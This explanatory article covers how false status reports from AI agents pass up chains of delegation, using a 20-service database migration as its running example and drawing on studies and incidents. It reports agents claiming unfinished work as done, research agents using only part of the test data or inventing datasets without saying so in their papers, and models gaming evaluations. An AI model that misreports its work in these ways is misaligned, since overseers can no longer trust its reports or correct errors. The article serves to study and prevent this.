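# How unverified status reports travel up chains of delegation, and how re-checking the work stops them

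## Tasks, reports and checks in a chain of delegation

Delegation is the transfer of a task from one party to another. The delegating party seldom watches the work and plans its next step when it receives a report that the task is finished. Companies, hospitals and building sites work this way, as do software systems in which one AI agent assigns work to others. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions such as editing files or running commands. The party that receives a task often delegates parts of it in turn, which creates a chain of delegation.

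The delegate returns a status report, which is a statement about the work such as "done", "tested" or "deployed", and takes a second to write. In a chain with several levels, a false report from the bottom can reach the top when each party in between writes a new report based on the last one without seeing the work. Auditors and reliability engineers dealt with this problem long before AI agents existed, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

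Tasks go down the chain and reports come back up. A handover is a step on the way up where a report passes from the party that wrote it to the party that will rely on it. "Downstream" here means later in the report's path, towards whoever ordered the work and will use the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, uses the word for the path of the tasks instead. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, "downstream" means towards C in that framework, but here it means towards A for a report that C writes.

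### The example: moving 20 services

A manager wants to move 20 software services from an old database to a new one and gives the job to an orchestrator, an AI agent that assigns subtasks and combines the results. The orchestrator divides the services among four team-lead agents. Each lead directs five worker agents, each of which moves one service. The worker copies the data, changes the setting that holds the database address, restarts the service and confirms that it reads from and writes to the new database.

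Every worker reports "done". Every lead reports "all five done". The manager reads "20 of 20 complete".

Suppose one of the workers is wrong. Service 14 issues invoices. Its worker copies the data, writes the new address into the configuration file, restarts the service, checks that the file contains the right address and reports "done". But a setting on the server overrides the address in the file, so the service keeps writing invoices to the old database.

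| Party | What it has seen | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Worker for service 14 | The copied data and the configuration file of service 14 | "Done" |
| The other 19 workers | One service each, their own | "Done", 19 times |
| Four team leads | Five messages each | "All five done", four times |
| Orchestrator | Four messages | "20 of 20 complete" |
| Manager | One message | A decision based on the message |

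The six parties above the workers have not seen a service, a database or a log. The manager's "20" looks like a count of services, but the orchestrator got it by adding four fives, and each lead got its five by counting messages. The only party that ever looked at service 14 is the one that made the mistake. Nor does the final message contain anything that would lead the manager back to it, since the number of the service, the name of the worker and the configuration file all dropped out on the way up. (How likely it is that all 20 reports are true is a matter of arithmetic, and the odds are worse than most people guess.)

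Commercial products already work like this. *Create custom subagents*, part of the documentation for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, describes subagents that each work in their own context window (the text the model has in view) and return only a summary. A subagent can start further subagents, down to five levels below the main conversation, but only the top-level subagent's summary reaches the main conversation. The example needs two of those levels, one for the leads and one for the workers. According to an Anthropic guide for developers, the parent receives only the subagent's final message, not the tool calls and results that came before it.

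Anthropic rightly presents this isolation as a benefit. Test output and search results run to thousands of lines, and would soon fill most of a parent agent's context if it received them all. Claude Code saves each subagent's transcript to a file, so the evidence about service 14 would be on disk, but the lead would not receive it.

### Work, artefacts and reports

The work in the example is the copying, editing and restarting, which is over by the time anybody reads about it. It leaves behind artefacts, things it produced or changed that someone can inspect: a configuration file, rows in the new database, a test log and the service as it now runs. The worker's "done" is a report about the work, and the lead's "all five done" summarises such reports.

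In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in a scheme for locating errors in failed agent runs. They put files, databases and services in one domain, "environment and artifacts", and messages, delegations and handoff records in another, "coordination state". A change in one domain does not cause a matching change in the other. For example, Anthropic notes in the same documentation that, until version 2.1.211 of Claude Code, the main agent sometimes reported results for a background subagent that had not finished.

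*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a report as the agent's complete account of its work at a given point, and a claim as a checkable statement in that report. It counts a claim as unfaithful if the records of the work contradict it, or if it goes further than the records support. An unfaithful claim can therefore be true. For example, a worker that tests one function of a service and then reports "everything works" has overstated its evidence, even if everything does work.

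The other term, false success, is narrower. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, defines it as a mismatch between an agent's claim of completion and the state of the environment. In one of the paper's examples, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund is already on its way to their card, but the database has no record of it. A reviewer can find a false success by checking the environment, and an unfaithful report by checking the records of what the agent did.

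For service 14, both the work and the report of "done" are faulty. The service is still writing to the old database, and the worker's records show no test of the running service. If the worker had written "address changed in the configuration file, running service not tested", the report would be faithful, even though the migration would still be incomplete. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent can report unfinished work accurately and successful work inaccurately, so the work and the report need separate checks.

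A lead can introduce an error when summarizing workers' reports. "All five workers reported done" would be true, and the lead has the evidence for it. Shortening it to "All five done" makes it false, and few readers of a progress summary would notice the missing verb.

A signed report can still be false. Tomašev and colleagues propose attestation, a signed statement that someone did or checked something, as the practical way to monitor long chains. B monitors C, writes a summary of C's performance, signs it cryptographically and sends it to A. When the finished work arrives, A checks B's part directly and, for C's part, checks the attestations that B verified it. They note that A must be able to trust B's ability to verify, for instance because a third party has certified B's monitoring process. The signature itself shows only who wrote the statement and that nobody altered it on the way.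 If B merely read "done" and signed, A has a genuine signature on a false claim that B checked the work. Wang and colleagues describe the same gap in an agent's stored information, where an integrity check can confirm that an item is intact even though its content is wrong.

### Three kinds of check

A party that receives a report can do one or more of three things. It can read the report and perhaps ask the sender a question or two. It can inspect an artefact. Or it can re-perform the work, which means repeating all or part of it and comparing the results.

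Financial auditors have formal names for the ways they gather evidence. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, lists inquiry, inspection and reperformance among other procedures. Inquiry, the closest of these to reading a report, means seeking information from knowledgeable people. Inspection means examining records in any medium or physically examining an asset. Reperformance means independently redoing a procedure that the company's staff originally carried out. The standard ranks evidence that the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained through someone else. Inquiry of company staff is not enough on its own to support a conclusion about whether a control works.

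The lead responsible for service 14 could try each of these checks. If it asks the worker whether the address is right, the worker can truthfully answer that the file contains the new address, and the lead learns nothing new. The result of an inspection depends on which artefact the lead inspects. The configuration file looks correct, but the new database holds no invoices from after the move. The result of re-performance likewise depends on which part of the work the lead repeats. Reading the file back a second time gives the same answer as the first, while issuing a test invoice and looking for it in the new database exposes the problem. A report that someone checked the work therefore gives little assurance unless the reader knows what the checker looked at.

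There would be little point in delegating if every recipient redid the work. A lead that repeated all five migrations would do the work of five workers on top of its own. If every lead did this and the orchestrator then repeated all 20 migrations, the company would pay for 60 migrations to get 20, and the manager would still have only a message to go on. Delegation saves effort only if most of the work is not redone, so each recipient has to accept most of what it receives on the basis of something that takes less effort than redoing the work.

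Tomašev and colleagues count verification as part of "delegation overhead", together with negotiation, contracts and the delegator's own reasoning. For some short, predictable and unimportant tasks, this overhead would exceed the task's value, and they suggest handling those directly, without the full delegation process. For all other tasks, the delegator has to decide how much checking to do. They also observe that a delegator can monitor a delegatee less when it trusts it more, which is sensible if the trust has a basis but risky if it comes from a series of "done" reports that nobody checked.

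Some checks take much longer than others. Reading a one-word message takes almost no time. If moving a service takes an hour and querying the new database for fresh rows takes a minute, checking twenty services this way takes 20 minutes, while repeating the migrations takes 20 hours. The query would have been enough for service 14. Not every task leaves behind something so quick to test. A thorough search that found nothing, for example, leaves very little to inspect.

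### Fault, error and failure

People often use "fault", "error" and "failure" interchangeably, but dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably rely on a computing system, distinguishes between them. The distinction is useful for following a false report up a chain. The usual definitions come from a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error.

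For service 14, the fault is the second setting on the server, which may have been there for years. It did no harm while both settings held the same address. Engineers call such a fault dormant. It became active when the worker changed only one of the addresses. The resulting error is that the invoice service is connected to a database the company is about to abandon. Customers notice nothing because the old database still works. The failure comes later, perhaps weeks later, when the manager relies on the report of "20 of 20 complete" to switch off the old database and invoicing stops.

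A check can still help between the fault and the failure. Avižienis and colleagues call an error detected if an error message or signal indicates its presence, and latent if it is present but undetected. The error in service 14 is latent, and the worker's "done" makes it harder to find than silence would have, because it gives the recipient no reason to look. Advani contrasts false success with a crash, a refusal or an explicit handoff, any of which would give the recipient some reason to look.

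The same three terms apply to the reports themselves. Avižienis and colleagues describe how an error spreads from a component A to a component B that relies on it. When the error reaches the service A delivers, that service becomes incorrect, and A's failure is an external fault for B. If the worker's service to the lead includes a truthful report, the false "done" is a failure of the worker and an external fault for the lead. It produces an error in the lead's tally, which is five instead of four. When the lead sends that tally to the orchestrator, the lead has failed too, and the orchestrator receives an external fault.

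Whether a false report is an error or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. To the manager, the 25 agents are a single system, and a false report still travelling between them is only an error inside it. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never become failures, because something overwrites the bad state, the system never needs it, or a safeguard catches it first. A lead that queried the new database before reporting would be such a safeguard. The worker would still have failed, but the manager would have read "19 of 20 complete" and left the old database running.

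The same paper defines trust as accepted dependence. The acceptance can be explicit, as in a contract, but it can also be unthinking, or unwilling where no alternative exists. The paper proposes measuring A's trust in B by the extent to which A has no means of tolerating B's failures. By that measure, the leads in the example trust their workers completely, since no step in their procedure would turn out differently if a "done" were false.

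## How false reports begin

Whether the leads are right to trust their workers depends partly on how often a worker's first report is wrong. Yang and colleagues measured this for coding agents. They drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, and took one complete report from each session that had one. Of these reports, 435 were about work. One author compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another checked the result. At least one claim was unfaithful in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those had two or more.

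The annotators did not mark a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had skipped a test. If they could not settle a claim, they left it open and kept the report in the total, so the true share among these 435 reports could be higher. But a report usually contains several claims, any of which could be wrong. Yang and colleagues later tested an automatic detector on 409 of the reports, which contained 2,356 settled claims, almost six per report. A worker that writes only "done" makes one claim, so 37% is not the chance that this claim is false.

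The sample also leans towards early adopters and leaves out companies' private code, because SWE-chat covers developers with public repositories who agreed to have their sessions logged. If a developer abandoned the agent's output, the session may have left no log, which would remove some of the worst cases. The researchers took one report per session, so a report from a long session was less likely to be selected than the only report from a short one. They say the figure applies only to their sample, not to SWE-chat as a whole.

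In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues searched 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and kept 16,118 such episodes. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by claiming that an upload, a test or a deployment had succeeded when the next turn showed otherwise. The only more common complaints were that the agent had broken an explicit instruction and that it had misunderstood what the developer wanted.

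That percentage is a share of complaints, so it does not measure how often reports are false. It also leaves out false reports that the developer missed or repaired without complaining, and the missed ones are those that travel up a chain.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of all episodes, but the number of episodes per user turn fell, so false reports may have become less frequent. The growth in share is not statistically significant within code-editor sessions alone or command-line sessions alone. Command-line sessions became more common over the period, which could account for part of the rise, because inaccurate self-reporting makes up 26.66% of their episodes, against 20.36% in editors.

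### What the false claims are about

Yang and colleagues reviewed 1,221 passages that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting, to find out what agents get wrong. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error, and classified 339 claims from these cases into four categories.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
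| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh and see all findings. The user interface still asked for 100. |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent added four to-do files to an existing six and reported 14. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent explained a missing message by claiming that the tool never prints it in a trial run. The user had a trial run that contained it. |
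| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent reported that a fix was in a set of changes that had merged over an hour before the fix existed. |

The counts add up to more than 339 because some claims belong to two categories. The 69.3% probably overstates the largest category's share of false claims in general, because users will complain about a feature that fails when they try it but may never notice a wrong explanation of a fault that has since gone away. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that starting from admitted errors favours the ones people notice.

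Overstated success takes several forms. In 110 claims, the agent declared a job complete when a required part was missing. In 71, the result did not work under a condition the agent had promised to cover. In 56, the agent treated a completed intermediate step as proof of the final effect. The worker for service 14 made this last mistake when it took an edited configuration file as proof that the service was using the new database.

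In one case, an agent was working on a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a project. The pull request came from a contributor's fork, which is the contributor's own copy of the project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the fork. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts and asked about it. The agent first pushed again under the branch name it expected, which changed nothing. It then found it had been using the wrong repository, pushed the work to the fork, and confirmed that the pull request contained the changes and could be merged.

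In another case, an agent pushed a fix for a live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The deployment system had returned a healthy result, but it was for an older commit (an earlier saved version of the code). Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not started.

In both cases the agent had done real work and could have shown evidence if a lead had asked for proof, but the evidence didn't establish what the agent had reported. One report was about where the merged code had gone, and the 225 passing tests showed only that the code worked. The other was about which version was live, and the health check showed only that the old version was running well.

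In the cases Yang and colleagues could trace, fixing such problems took a median of three further messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent activity. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took far longer.

### Failures that agents report as successes

Advani studied whether agents admit their failures, using tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests and a program checks the resulting state of the database. Of 9,876 runs by eight models, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message, and a hand check of 200 of them agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of cases.

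In the airline and retail tasks, 45 to 48% of failures were false successes. In the telecom tasks, the figure was 3%.

These figures are shares of failed runs, and most runs succeeded. About one in ten of all airline and retail runs ended in a false claim of success. The recipient sees only the final message, so they need to know what share of success claims are false. Assuming every successful run ended with a claim of success, and excluding failures with ambiguous messages, that share was about 12% in airline and retail and less than half a percent in telecom.

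Telecom may differ from airline and retail because the simulated customer can also act and can check the state independently, for example when the task is to repair a device. In airline and retail, only the agent can change the records. If a telecom agent announces a repair and the customer can see that it failed, the agent will probably hear about it before the conversation ends. This would explain the gap and suggest that adding checks at the bottom of a chain can help, but Advani presents it as a hypothesis. There is only one telecom domain, with 15 false successes, and its tasks also differ from the others in ways unrelated to who can check the result.

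On the same benchmark, false successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. That second model is a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers, so longer deliberation evidently does not guarantee an honest report.

Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday applications such as music, shopping and payments. Here the agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database field, so its claim is unambiguous. Among failed runs with an explicit status, the agent reported "success" in 75.8%. The rate was highest on the easiest tasks, at 88.2%, and fell to 70.1% on the hardest. The models are old (they include GPT-4o), so these rates are a poor guide to current agents.

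Advani had to leave out two of the four agent designs in AppWorld because they always wrote "success" when they finished, whatever had happened. A lead that received "success" from such a worker would learn only that the worker had stopped. This behavior comes from the program around the model, so a better model would not remove it.

### Research agents that leave things out

A scientific paper is also a report on work, and it gives its author many more ways to mislead than a one-word message does. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that run experiments and write papers on their own. They invented a task that could not have been in the underlying models' training data. The systems had to work out the hidden rule that determines which sequences of coloured shapes count as correct. In one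 experiment, the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. Even a perfect method should then score only about 80% or 70%, and a higher score would suggest that the system had cheated.

Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 trained on the test data. But in one of its 20 runs, Agent Laboratory reported a score of 71% where the ceiling was 70%, and its code showed that it had evaluated its method on only part of the test data. In another run it made up a dataset and scored 66%, which was far enough below the ceiling that it would not have made a reader suspicious. Agent Laboratory disclosed neither change in its papers. The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or generated new data in five runs, and it sometimes left this out of its papers too.

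Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which experiments to write up. They took five candidate studies ranked from best to worst, swapped the test scores so that the worst study had the best score, and left the training and validation results unchanged. A system that relied on those results would have made the same choice as before, but both systems systematically favoured the studies with high test scores. Researchers are supposed to use test data only once, at the end, because the best of several test scores is partly luck. A paper that reports only the best score can therefore mislead readers even if every sentence in it is accurate.

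Shah has described the findings in stronger terms. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which relays a report in *Science*, Shah told a conference on research integrity that the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. In the runs described above, the agent instead ran a real experiment on data it had substituted, then did not mention the substitution. When it invented a dataset, it wrote in its log that this was to make training or prototyping faster. A human researcher might do the same, intending to run the full data later. The paper misleads its readers either way, but the log suggests that the agent took a shortcut and left it out of the write-up, which is easier to prevent than a plan to deceive.

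### What developers measure

Anthropic tests how honestly its models summarise coding work and reports the results in system cards, the documents that describe how a model was tested before release. The model receives a finished transcript containing failures a user would probably miss, such as failed tests or missing features, and has to summarise it. According to Digital Applied's (2026) review of the system card for Claude Fable 5, that model's summaries were dishonest 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6.

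This large improvement suggests that the rates in older studies may not hold for newer models. The SWE-chat sessions that Tang and colleagues used date from January to April 2026, before the release of Fable 5. However, the test is narrower than real work, because the model summarises a prepared transcript that contains the evidence of failure. In the pull request case, nothing in the agent's test results pointed to a problem, and to find it the agent would have had to look up which branch the pull request tracked.

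OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure combines many kinds of behaviour, so it does not show whether false reports became rarer.

### Misreading, inference and reward

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why agents overstate their work. The simplest is that agents honestly misread their results. The agent that reported 14 to-do files instead of 10 had nothing to gain from the higher number. Another agent in Yang and colleagues' collection ran a code checker, kept only the line of output giving the number of files checked, and reported "All clean". The checker prints the file count even when it finds problems, and a later run found one.

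Misreading alone seems unlikely to explain why agents so often report unfinished work as finished. Random misreading should also lead them to report successes as failures, and about as often, but none of the eleven subtypes that Yang and colleagues identified covers understated success. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their cases came from a category that Tang and colleagues had defined largely by premature claims of success.

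Most of the cases are better explained by agents inferring more than their evidence supports. The agent correctly observes one thing and reports another that usually goes with it. One agent tested a plugin in isolation with a simulated client, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start normally in the real program, but it hung. In a case about missing sound, a delegated assessment suggested that one audio component might not be receiving a signal. After a single handover, the final report stated as fact that the component carries no audio.

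Advani found traces of the same process in Qwen3-Max-Thinking's reasoning. In runs that ended in false success, the model tended to reason about why the action should have worked and then report that it had, without checking the state of the system. This evidence comes from one model on one benchmark, and a written chain of thought is not a complete record of how a model reaches its answer. But the pattern fits the cases from real sessions, in which the agents had usually done most of the work and had some reason to expect success.

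Inference does not explain why the agents so readily stop at the favourable conclusion. Tang and colleagues suggest that training is the cause. Developers can easily reward code that passes its tests and responses that sound finished, but they have much more difficulty measuring whether an agent described its own work honestly. A model trained this way would improve faster at coding than at reporting. Their data are consistent with this, since coding errors fell as a share of complaints while false reports rose, but as noted above, the rise is uncertain. Their logs also provide little evidence about causes. Almost half of the cause labels for inaccurate self-reporting were "cannot determine".

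Other evidence shows that the mechanism is at least possible. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a project that trained a model to predict how a software environment would respond to an agent and used another model to judge the predictions. The trained model learned to insert assurances of success, which raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate. Advani found that models acting as judges give credit for confident closing language whether or not the task succeeded, so an agent trained on such judgments could learn to do the same. OpenAI's card for Astra has a section on "oversight gaming", in which a model acts on its reasoning about how it will be graded in a way that undermines the evaluation.

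The differences between models also support the training explanation. On the same tau2-bench tasks, the share of failures that models presented as successes ranged from 13% to 79%, and on Anthropic's test the rate fell from 65.2% for one of the company's models to 4.6% for another. Because the models faced the same tasks, these gaps must come from how developers build them, although the lower rates could reflect better reading of evidence as much as better incentives. Separating the two would require training otherwise identical models with and without a reward for accurate reporting and giving them the same tasks. Yang and colleagues propose such a comparison as future work.

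The explanations can also be true together. A model that is rewarded more for a confident ending may learn to accept weaker evidence for it, which would look like poor inference. The difference matters to the report's recipient mainly when they ask the agent to look again. An agent that misread a line may well correct itself, but one that has learned to sound finished may just repeat that the work is done.

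### When the reporter knows the truth

People misread and overgeneralise too, but they also knowingly send slanted reports. In *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting*, Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) surveyed software project managers about their reports to executives. The managers biased their reports 60% of the time, and were twice as likely to make a project look better than they believed it was as to make it look worse. About 40% of reports were therefore slanted upwards and 20% downwards.

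The researchers combined these answers with a mathematical model that also allowed for managers' honest mistakes about their own projects. They estimated that only 10 to 15% of the biased reports described the project accurately. This happened only when a manager overrated a project and then reported it as worse than they believed, so the two errors cancelled out. The estimate relies on what managers said about themselves, since nobody compared the reports with the actual state of the projects. Managers have little reason to exaggerate how often they mislead their superiors, so the true rate of bias may be higher.

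Managers who report a project as worse than it is may expect trouble later and want to keep some good news in reserve or hold expectations down. An executive who corrects for bias by assuming that every project is somewhat worse than reported will therefore be too pessimistic about some of them.

People are also reluctant to pass on bad news even when it reflects badly on nobody. In *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970), Rosen and Tesser told participants in an experiment that another participant should phone home about some news. They told some that the news was good and others that it was bad. The participants were not responsible for the news, but they were less willing to say what kind it was when it was bad. Many passed on only the message to call home. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages".

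The experiment used strangers and a single message, so it cannot show how often employees hold back bad news at work. But the participants had less reason to stay silent than most employees do. A worker who reports a failed task is usually admitting their own failure to someone who decides their pay. The participants' messages were true but incomplete, as when a contractor reports that the wiring is in but not that it has not passed inspection.

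Sometimes an honest report is not a realistic option. In *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015) examined compliance reporting in the US Army, drawing on discussions with officers. They cite an earlier Army study which found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days, so at least 41 days of training could not take place as prescribed. If every commander still reports full compliance, some of the reports must be false, which is clear without inspecting any unit.

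Wong and Gerras studied how officers came to sign false reports, but did not measure how many reports were false. Many officers did not think of it as lying and used expressions such as "checking the box". They had stopped treating the form as a statement about training and saw it as one more task to finish. The AppWorld agents that always wrote "success" were doing much the same thing, because their designers had given them no other way to finish.

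## Why each handover lets a false report through

A false report does harm only when somebody relies on it, so every recipient has a chance to stop it. In the migration example, the lead responsible for service 14 received five messages that all read "done". Four were true, and the fifth looked no different. Even a careful lead could have passed it on, because several ordinary features of a handover help false reports get through.

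### Summaries drop conditions and doubts

Conditions and doubts are easy to cut from a summary because the main claim makes sense without them. Suppose the worker for service 14 had written "address changed, should work unless a server setting overrides it". A lead with one line to cover five services would probably shorten this to "service 14 moved", and the orchestrator would not know to check the server setting.

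*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of loss among AI agents. Four models answered questions that required web searches, such as the release years of five books or the growth rates of four countries. In one setup, a single agent searched and wrote the answer. In the others, an orchestrator without web access passed items to worker agents called executors, which could search, and received only their final answers. One executor could not open a World Bank page because the site blocks automated visitors. It did not mention this, so the orchestrator kept sending out requests that failed for the same reason.

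After a website refused access to a page, single agents still answered about 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% for orchestrators that had to delegate and 52% for those that could choose whether to delegate. The executors' silence about these refusals may not explain the whole gap, since refusals were also more common in the delegated setups and may have affected harder items.

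As a remedy, the researchers told executors to report the pages they could not open, and tested this with two models on the questions about growth rates. GPT-5's accuracy when it had to delegate rose from 35% to 44%, but the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell by about as much. Each condition had only 120 items, so both changes could be due to chance. Even with the instruction, GPT-5 scored far below the 89% it reached working alone.

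Sometimes the format of an answer, such as a single year, doesn't show whether an agent found it or guessed it. When a user asked about *The Calamity Club*, a novel from 2026, GPT-5 as orchestrator told an executor to look for a film of that name. The novel appeared in the executor's search results three times, but the executor guessed 1913, and the orchestrator gave that year as its final answer.

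### The recipient cannot look

The orchestrator could not have noticed the novel in the search results, because only the executor had them. A single agent that made the same wrong assumption would at least have had the results available to it.

Even a recipient with access may lack the time or skill to use it. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, a position paper on delegating work to AI, Lumbroso (2026) points out that several coding agents ask people to approve commands whose consequences they cannot realistically judge in the time available. He also describes having AI agents build a mobile application on a platform he did not know. He could tell whether the application did what he wanted by trying each function and looking at screenshots. He could also read the agents' reasons for their technical choices and object to them, but he would have needed someone else to verify them.

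A recipient who cannot check the work may also reject a true report. In one of Stojanovska and colleagues' runs, an executor correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The orchestrator remembered the year as 2022 and, with no other evidence, concluded, "Subagent is wrong."

Such rejections were rare. Orchestrators challenged about 3% of all answers but only 0.2 to 0.3% of correct ones, so most of the answers they challenged were wrong. They more often sent the same question out again, doing so for 6 to 9% of correct answers. But between a quarter and a third of final answers in the delegated setups were wrong, so orchestrators were far more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a correct one. None of the four models is among today's strongest. Newer models may judge answers better, but they would still need evidence to judge them by.

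### Each level assumes that another has checked

The worker for service 14 might skip the final test, assuming that the lead will run one because the lead is responsible for the team's result. The lead might assume that no worker would write "done" without testing. The orchestrator, with two levels below it, may be even more confident that someone has tested the work. Each assumption is reasonable, and adding another level of management makes each one easier to believe without adding a test.

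Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 14 of them, an agent voiced uncertainty, for instance by writing "please verify", and nobody acted on it. In another run, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Such a report is worse than no check, because it gives the next recipient a good reason to stop looking.

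Agents can make the same assumption about software. Some agents in the study gave a tool a placeholder where it needed real input, such as dummy text instead of a Google Maps access key, and the tool returned a success message. An agent may take that message as proof that its input was valid, even though the tool never checked the input.

### Copies appear to confirm each other

A more careful recipient compares the report with a second document, but this doesn't catch the error if both rely on the same false claim. Suppose the worker for service 14 also ticks the service off in a shared tracker, and a dashboard counts the ticks. The manager finds 20 of 20 in both the orchestrator's summary and the dashboard, but for service 14, both figures rely on one worker's belief about one configuration file. A count of services that had written to the new database that day would have been a more useful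 comparison, because it doesn't depend on what the worker reported.

Published reports can multiply in the same way. In October 2025, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published a study of how companies use AI agents. According to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, only five of the study's 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources. GPTZero has an interest in such findings because it sells the tool it used for the check, but Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI* says the Financial Times verified these. KPMG withdrew the study. How much KPMG used AI to write it is unconfirmed.

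Some of the errors would have been easy to find. The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations* lists several organisations, including the bank UBS and Transport for London, that called the study's claims about their use of AI untrue or misleading. A phone call to any of them would have revealed the problem. One statistic conflicted with another KPMG publication from the same month. A KPMG spokesperson said the firm expects its staff to validate content and verify sources, but KPMG has not explained whether somebody checked and missed the errors or everyone assumed somebody else had checked.

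The study had been public for more than seven months when GPTZero published its findings. GPTZero worries that news articles, blog posts and language models will repeat the study's claims, according to TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of*. Anyone who looks up one of those claims may then find several pages that agree because they all copied the same study, which no longer exists.

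### The report becomes the record

Once a recipient accepts a report, other people start to rely on it. In the migration example, a colleague who plans the nightly backups might read in the tracker that all 20 services have moved and take the old database off the schedule. New invoices would then have no backup. The colleague would be relying on a worker's claim without having decided to accept it, because the tracker lists service 14 as moved but doesn't show who thought so or why.

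Wang and colleagues traced how errors enter the working notes of AI agents. The median error entered less than a fifth of the way through a run. In 74 of the 95 runs, agents kept the error and used it again. Human reviewers had already marked the step they considered decisive in 88 of the runs, and in 37 of these the error had entered before that step. Usually a plan or a fact sheet already contained the wrong assumption, and the marked step acted on it.

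In an extreme example from a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. It had noted that it had asked Alex, and it never checked whether that was true.

A recipient can even get a report that no agent wrote. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of those 26, the program running the agents then printed a final answer anyway, which a recipient could not have told from a real one.

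### Evidence that nobody used

False reports can get through even when there is evidence against them. Wang and colleagues found that 68 of the 95 failed runs (72%) contained contradicting evidence before the failure, and in 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. In 41 of the 60, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on as before.

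Noticing the problem did not help much either. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%), and usually this was the agent that had made the mistake or its orchestrator. Across the whole sample, agents responded in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error and only four removed part of it. When agents made a new plan, they typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same problem returned in a different form.

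These figures are somewhat uncertain because an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, did all the annotation, and the researchers did not measure its agreement with human annotators. Claude also had the outcomes of the failed runs it read, and contradicting evidence is easier to spot in hindsight.

More importantly, the sample contains only failures. If an agent had noticed an error and removed it completely, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out. Selecting only failures therefore almost guaranteed that the study would find no successful repairs, and it probably made the 88% higher than it would be across all runs. The study does show that evidence doesn't stop a false report unless somebody compares the two, and these systems often left that comparison to agents that were busy with something else.

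*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) appears to show the opposite, that errors shrink as they pass from agent to agent, but this may only be because the last model in its chains scores better on the measure used. Chains of models answered general questions, with each model revising the text of those before it. In chains of three, the average score for unsupported claims fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last. But the first agents' average matches GPT-5.3's overall average to six decimal places, and the last agents' average matches LLaMA-3-70B's in the same way, so it seems that GPT-5.3 always came first in these chains and LLaMA always last. The paper also announces experiments with deliberately planted errors but gives no separate results for them.

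A team lead could learn little from this experiment even if it were sound. The questions covered topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, so a later model could correct an earlier one from its own knowledge. A lead knows nothing about service 14 except what the worker reports.

### Reports that seek approval

Senders also contribute to the problem, because they know who will read the report and what that reader would like to see. Lumbroso distinguishes "cybernetic" language, which coordinates action and succeeds when the recipient does what the sender wants, from "epistemic" language, which coordinates understanding and succeeds when it matches the facts and the recipient can check that it does. Asking for approval is fine, but problems start when a sender writes something that looks like an explanation and chooses its content to win approval.

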